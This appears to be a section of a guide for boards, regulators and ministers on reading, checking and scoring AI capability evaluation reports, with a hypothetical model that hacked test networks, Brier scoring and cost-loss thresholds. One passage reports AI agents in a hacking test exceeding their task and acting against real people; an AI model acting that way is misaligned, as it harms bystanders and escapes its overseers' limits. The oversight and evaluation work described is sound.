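The expiry date reflects the pace of progress. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that the best models can complete grows by almost 80% in three months. Larch 4 may not change, but people will find better ways to use it, and they will start to repeat the statement about it as if it applied to AI in general.

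#### Which fields have been tested

| Field | Support for it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Counts of papers that overgeneralize | Proposal |
| Test and conditions | Cases where different conditions changed the score | Proposal |
| Result with range | Experiments on readers' trust | Rests on experiments |
| Lower bound | Cases where testers underestimated a model | Proposal |
| Likelihood in words and numbers | Experiments on readers' understanding | Rests on experiments |
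| Confidence, and why | Trials of labels for the quality of evidence, but mixed results in intelligence | Partly tested |
| Reporting chain | The arithmetic of secondhand reports | Proposal |
| Dissent in the dissenter's words | Intelligence agencies' practice of reporting disagreements | Proposal |
| What would change the judgment | ODNI's directive and STREAM both ask for it | Proposal |
| Expiry date | The speed of AI progress | Proposal |

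The one-page report as a whole is also a proposal, and the experiments behind it measured trust and understanding, not whether anyone made better decisions. A legislative committee could run a simple trial. Half the members would read the paragraph about Larch 4, half would read the one-page report, and each would write down how likely the model is to succeed against a defended network. If the second group's answers were closer to 25% than the first group's, the report would at least be conveying what its writer meant.

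### Two sentences for speech

Most reports end up as something a person says aloud, so the writer should supply the words. For Larch 4 they could be:

> Larch 4 took over 18 of 60 small test networks, but nobody was defending them. We think there's about a one-in-four chance that it could take over a defended company network, though nobody has tried that yet.

If each sentence contains a claim, a number and the main caveat, someone quoting the report has to cut a sentence in half to drop the caveat, which is harder to do by accident than leaving out the next sentence. The AI Security Institute's letter to Prime Minister Burnham had its caveat in the middle of the warning, and the caveat survived when he read the sentence to MPs. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case and no experiment has compared putting the caveat in the same sentence with putting it in the next one.

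The second sentence gives the reason for low confidence ("Nobody has tried that yet") instead of the label "low confidence", which readers might mistake for an estimate of likelihood.

### Changes for a board, a regulator and a minister

Every overseer should get the same facts about Larch 4, but the order and the attachments can differ. Reuel and colleagues built their cards this way, with a single record presented in one view for researchers and another for policy readers. They interviewed 12 people about what each group needed, but the interviews don't show that policy readers understand their version better.

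| Overseer | Put first | Add | Attach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | The decision that management wants | The highest risk the board has said it will accept, and any tests still unfinished | The full test report and the dissenter's own memo |
| Regulator | The exact claim, in the same words for every developer | A figure wherever the rules would allow a word such as "moderate" | The logs, or a statement from an institute that has read them |
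| Minister | The two sentences for speech | What the minister has to decide, by when, and whether it can be reversed | The one-page report |

Suppose Larch 4's developer wants to release it on January 15. The directors most need to know that the test against defenders is due in February, because they can postpone the release by a few weeks to wait for it. If this is listed ninth on the page, in the item on what would change the judgment, they may approve the release before they notice it.

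A regulator with reports on five models may want to know which needs attention first. It can't compare one developer's "one attempt in ten against a watched network" with another's "meaningful help to attackers", so it should write a single claim and have every developer estimate how likely that claim is to be true of its model.

A minister can't delay the release but may be able to pay for better hospital security. If the main estimate is 25% and a dissenter's is 60%, the minister might start with steps that are cheap and easy to reverse. The dissent therefore belongs in the minister's version too, even though it is usually the first thing people cut when shortening a report.

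### Busy readers, empty forms and secrets

Some overseers will want only one line. They can have the first of the two spoken sentences if they need to know what happened in the test, or the second if they have to act on what might happen next. Replacing the number with a hedge such as "estimated" or "potentially" to save space is a mistake, because the experiments suggest that readers barely notice a single hedging word. ODNI also directs analysts to put the main message first, which lends some expert support to giving hurried readers a short version.

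A more serious drawback is the work of filling in the form. Reuel and colleagues point out that developers and evaluators have not widely adopted earlier forms, partly because people had to copy out information they had already published. Their system gathers most of this information automatically. An overseer can limit the work by asking for a full page only when a report could change a decision.

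People can also start filling in forms by habit, as American analysts' tendency to choose "moderate" confidence suggests. A field that always has the same answer gives the reader no information. According to the National Intelligence University, the US Defense Intelligence Agency ran a pilot in 1976 that used percentages for probability and letters for confidence in the sources, then ended it. The Larch 4 form could also become a routine, with "none" entered under dissent every month and an expiry date that nobody checks.

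Requiring a reason after each rating helps, because copying a reason from last month's report looks lazier than copying only the rating. An overseer can also pick one line from each report and ask to see the document it is based on. If a field hasn't affected a decision or prompted a question in a year, the overseer should drop it.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a full account of how a model attacked a network might help someone else repeat the attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure for biological tests. Developers would publish the main findings and a study's limitations, share detailed methods within trusted networks, and keep specific weaknesses in their models private. The forum is an industry group, but these categories would suit a government as well.

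The forum adds that the right level may depend on the results. That is sensible, since an alarming finding may be dangerous to publish, but the public version could then be least informative when the findings are most worrying. As a partial remedy, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer can leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement about them in the report.

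A secret entry on the one-page form should therefore never be blank. For Larch 4 it might read, "Attack method withheld because it would help criminals. The institute has read it and agrees that it supports the 25%." The overseer then knows that something is missing, why, who has seen it and whether the conclusion depends on it, and none of this would help an attacker.

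## Check the reports, score them and decide when to act

A report can be complete and clearly written but still wrong. An overseer who doubts it can look for a source of the same facts that doesn't depend on the people who wrote the report.

### Five ways to check a report

| Way to check | What it can catch | What it costs | Who uses it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Mistakes in the original test, including under-elicitation | Weeks of specialists' time, and some danger | The AI Security Institute, METR, SecureBio |
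| A direct line to the researchers | Caveats that intermediaries dropped | An hour or two, and some annoyed managers | The AI Security Institute, whose directors wrote to the prime minister |
| Protected dissent | Objections that managers overruled or never heard | Time spent on mistaken complaints | Large AI developers, under California law |
| A second adviser with different interests | Facts the first adviser had a reason to leave out | A fee, and disputes the overseer can't settle alone | US intelligence agencies, which report each other's disagreements |
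| Trying the model | Claims that ordinary use contradicts | An afternoon, and the risk of trusting a vivid impression | The British government, in its own cyber defense |

#### What outside reviewers find

In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small internal survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

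METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the August report and again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A director who asked only whether METR agreed about the risk would have heard "yes" both times. A more useful question is what the reviewer would have concluded from the company's evidence alone.

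Such reviews take a lot of work. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates of 1.1 to 2.9 times.

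Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A test of public models would miss these.

Testing can also be dangerous. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most of its testing by October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that someone stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that others probed its systems in May. It believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

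Secrecy is another obstacle, because developers want to protect their models and testers want to protect their questions. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that protected both. The nonprofit AVERI sent encrypted questions into a sealed area of Google's computers, where the model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered them. AVERI didn't see the model's inner workings, and Google couldn't have trained the model on the questions because it didn't see them.

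Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't usually make standardized claims that an outsider could prove or disprove. An auditor can check whether a model took over 18 of 60 networks, but not whether it is "broadly safe". An overseer should therefore specify the exact claim before paying anyone to check it.

#### Researchers, dissenters and second advisers

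The easiest check is often to send the summary to someone who ran the test and ask what is missing or too strong. The researcher may be too attached to the work, or may not know about safeguards that another team added, so the overseer should show the researcher's comments to the briefer and ask for a reply.

A direct line works only if people feel safe using it, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows why they may not. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on safety an anonymous way to report serious dangers. Directors must hear about those reports at least once a quarter, so a director who has never seen one should ask whether any were made but not passed on.

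Independent researchers who test AI models may also need protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer comprehensively protected those who tested its models, and proposed a "safe harbor" for research done in good faith.

A second adviser is most useful if their interests differ from the first one's. A hospital hearing from a company that sells AI security tools could also ask its insurer, which would cover the losses from an attack but earns nothing from the tools. Each should comment on the same written claim. If they agree despite their conflicting interests, that is fairly good evidence for the claim, unless both are relying on the same test.

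#### What an overseer can learn from using a model

An overseer who has heard that AI can't summarize a contract can test it on a few old contracts they know well. As with any other test, success would disprove the claim, but failure would be much weaker evidence that the claim is true. This method is also useless for judging dangerous abilities, since public models usually refuse requests to demonstrate them.

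Governments can try models on a larger scale. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots helped find and fix over 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. Officials can now compare developers' claims with their own experience, though the total doesn't show how many of those weaknesses older tools would have found.

### Who can insist on a check

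In August 2026 the journal *Science* published an article called *Who checks what AI can do?* The answer depends on the country.

Britain's public tester, the AI Security Institute, is skilled but has little legal power. It can't compel companies to share their models and relies on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The institute is also helping to develop best practice, but it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to impose requirements. The government is considering how companies might report serious AI incidents and near misses, but hasn't settled the details.

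The United States relies on both promises and rules. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) discusses an executive order that provides for a classified benchmark for certain models. Freedman and Hadfield's *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, which has not become law and would have licensed independent organizations verify developers' claims.

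The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers that don't cooperate.

A British minister should therefore ask whether any company has refused or limited access, since the lack of a bad result may only mean that nobody ran the test. A European official can ask why the Commission hasn't used its powers. A company's directors can order a test themselves without a new law.

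### Keep score

An overseer needs a record of many claims to judge how much to trust a briefer, because checking one report shows only whether that report was right. The record should include each claim's exact wording, its probability, the date by which the answer will be known and who will decide what happened.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Take the stated probability as a decimal, subtract 1 if the claim came true or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. A claim given 70% scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average over all the claims:

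Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

Here N is the number of claims, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the claim turned out to be true and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%.

Suppose a briefer made 20 claims over a year about what new models would be able to do.

| Stated probability | Claims | Came true | Share true | Sum of squared errors |
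|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.85 |
| 30% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 1.25 |
| 70% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0.05 |
| All | 20 | 12 | 60% | 3.00 |

The Brier score is 3.00 / 20, or 0.15. Comparing the first and fourth columns shows the briefer's calibration. In every row, slightly more claims came true than the briefer expected, so this briefer may be underestimating AI. But one different outcome in any row would move that row's share by 20 percentage points, so 20 claims are too few to be sure.

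#### Evidence from Canadian intelligence

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked the accuracy of 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had put numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports from 2005 to 2011, and outside experts worked out what had happened. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases.

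Mandel and Barnes split the Brier score into three parts. The first is how unpredictable the events were as a group, measured by multiplying the share that happened by the share that didn't. The second is discrimination, or how well the forecaster separated events that happened from those that didn't. The third is calibration error.

| | Invented briefer | Canadian analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | 0.240 | 0.240 |
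| Minus discrimination | 0.100 | 0.182 |
| Plus calibration error | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.074 |

The invented briefer is slightly better calibrated than the Canadians but much worse at telling which claims will come true, and therefore less useful.

The Canadians erred mainly by being too cautious. Events they gave a 75% chance happened closer to 90% of the time. Mandel and Barnes showed that adjusting the probabilities afterwards would have removed most of the error, but they warned other organizations not to copy the adjustment without first studying their own forecasts.

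Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the study but suspected that many of the questions were easy, since more than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01. Nearly all concerned events less than a year away. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes examined 3,622 forecasts and found no evidence that easy topics were the main explanation. An overseer should still choose some of the questions, because a briefer can get an excellent score by predicting only the obvious.

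Tetlock and Mellers also objected that the Brier score treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. An analyst who was wrong only once, about World War III, would score very well. Overseers should therefore list the most harmful misses and false alarms separately.

#### Why so few organizations keep score

Mandel and Barnes give four reasons. Analysts seldom use numbers, organizations don't routinely track what happened, researchers had only recently explained how to measure accuracy, and some people may fear what a scorecard would reveal.

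Adding probabilities to a report afterward is a poor substitute for including them from the start. *Too soon to tell* discusses a study in which readers estimated the probabilities implied by intelligence reports. Their estimates were strongly correlated with their own opinions, so the study's scores may partly reflect the readers' views rather than the reports.

Vague claims are another problem. About a fifth of the Canadian forecasts with numbers were too imprecise to tell clearly whether they had come true, even though the analysts had tried to be specific.

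Checking and scoring reports seems worthwhile, because past accuracy is some guide to future accuracy. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that people's forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent in a two-year tournament with 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts. Training in probability and working in teams that shared information also predicted better results.

A forecast is best judged on its agreed date. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. By March the forecast seemed much too low, yet METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is inside that range. But the November figure comes from a new set of tasks, so somebody still has to decide which set counts, and it would have been better to settle that in January.

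### Allow for a report's age

A report on the best AI systems can be accurate when it comes out and misleading by the time an overseer uses it. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's latest trend suggests, an old figure is too low by this factor:

2^(age in months / 3.6)

For a six-month-old figure, the multiplier is 2^1.67, or about 3.2, so a time horizon of five hours measured in June would suggest about 16 hours in December.

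| Age of the figure | Too low by, if horizons double every 3.6 months | Too low by, if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

A figure's age runs from the date of the test, not the report. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered events only up to July 15. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thought this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Because these reports can be six months apart, a director could be relying on a seven-month-old figure just before the next report arrives. On METR's trend, that figure would be too low by a factor of about 3.8.

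This correction assumes that the trend has continued since the test and that the old figure described the best model available at the time. It doesn't apply to an individual model, which may not have changed. A time horizon three times as long also doesn't mean that the danger is three times as great.

The correction also assumes that the overseer cares about tasks like METR's. Naam argues that time horizons for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. An overseer concerned with office work should probably make a smaller correction.

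Updating an old figure also preserves any error it already had. When ErnestScribbler accounted for people who had tried METR's tasks and failed, the models' estimated time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. If there is time to run a new test, that is better than correcting the old figure.

### Decide when a number is precise enough

More checking always seems prudent, but it helps only if the answer could change what the overseer does. The 30% threshold for the hospital's protection came from a simple rule. If a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L that otherwise has a probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so acting is better when:

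p > C/L

If C is 10 and L is 200, the overseer should act whenever the chance of the loss is above 5%. In an earlier example, an overseer who saw a test result was 67% sure of a claim, but one who heard about it through two intermediaries should have been only 37% sure. If the loss will happen when the claim is true and the overseer does nothing, both figures are above the threshold and the overseer should act in either case.

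| Measure | C | L | Act above | At 37% | At 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | 10 | 200 | 5% | Act | Act |
| Postponing a release | 100 | 200 | 50% | Don't act | Act |
| Canceling the product | 160 | 200 | 80% | Don't act | Don't act |

Two advisers who disagree about whether the figure is 37% or 67% don't need to resolve it if they are only deciding whether to add monitoring, because either figure leads to the same decision. But the decision to postpone the release depends on which figure is right, so somebody should look up the original result.

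The overseer can calculate how much it is worth to look up the original result. Without it, the overseer who is 37% sure would not postpone the release, and would face an average loss of about 74. There is about a 52% chance that the original result was a pass, in which case the overseer would postpone and lose 100. If it was a fail, the risk falls to just over 5% and the average loss to about 11. Looking up the result therefore reduces the average loss to about 57, so it is worth up to 17. It is worth nothing for the monitoring decision, because even a failed test would leave the risk just above the 5% threshold.

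The rule is only as reliable as the values of C and L, which are usually guesses. If L could be anything from 100 to 400, the threshold for monitoring is between 2.5% and 10%, so the overseer should still monitor at a probability of 37%. The threshold for postponing the release is between 25% and 100%, so the overseer needs a better estimate of both the loss and the probability. If a measure would prevent only half the loss, its threshold doubles.

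#### False alarms, delay and harm that can't be undone

An overseer who follows this rule will often seem to have been wrong. Someone who acts on 20 warnings, each with a 5% chance of being true, should expect 19 false alarms. If each measure costs 10, all 20 cost 200, and on average they prevent one loss of 200. Someone who doesn't act on 40% risks because the threshold is 50% will also suffer the loss four times in ten without having made a mistake.

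False alarms may also make people ignore the next warning, which belongs in C, and a missed danger may destroy trust in the regulator, which belongs in L. Tetlock and Mellers warn that intelligence agencies under political pressure tend to raise more alarms after missing an attack and fewer after a false alarm, but that neither change makes them better at telling real dangers from imaginary ones.

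Waiting for better evidence can also do harm. If there is a 1% chance that a loss of 200 will happen during a month's delay, and acting now would prevent it, the delay adds an expected loss of 2. It is worth accepting that loss to run a test that could save 17, but not to run one that couldn't change the decision. Postponing a useful product also does harm, for example to patients who would have benefited from it in the meantime.

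Some harm is permanent. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, which is a good reason to require stronger evidence of safety before releasing a model for download. But caution can also do permanent harm, if a company closes or a patient dies waiting for a treatment. Overseers therefore need finite values for both L and C, since an infinite L would require them to act on every rumor and an infinite C would stop them from ever acting.

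Cheap, reversible steps usually make sense at a lower probability of danger than expensive, permanent ones. A regulator who is 37% sure of a danger could require monitoring now, commission a test for next month and decide in advance what result would justify postponing the release.
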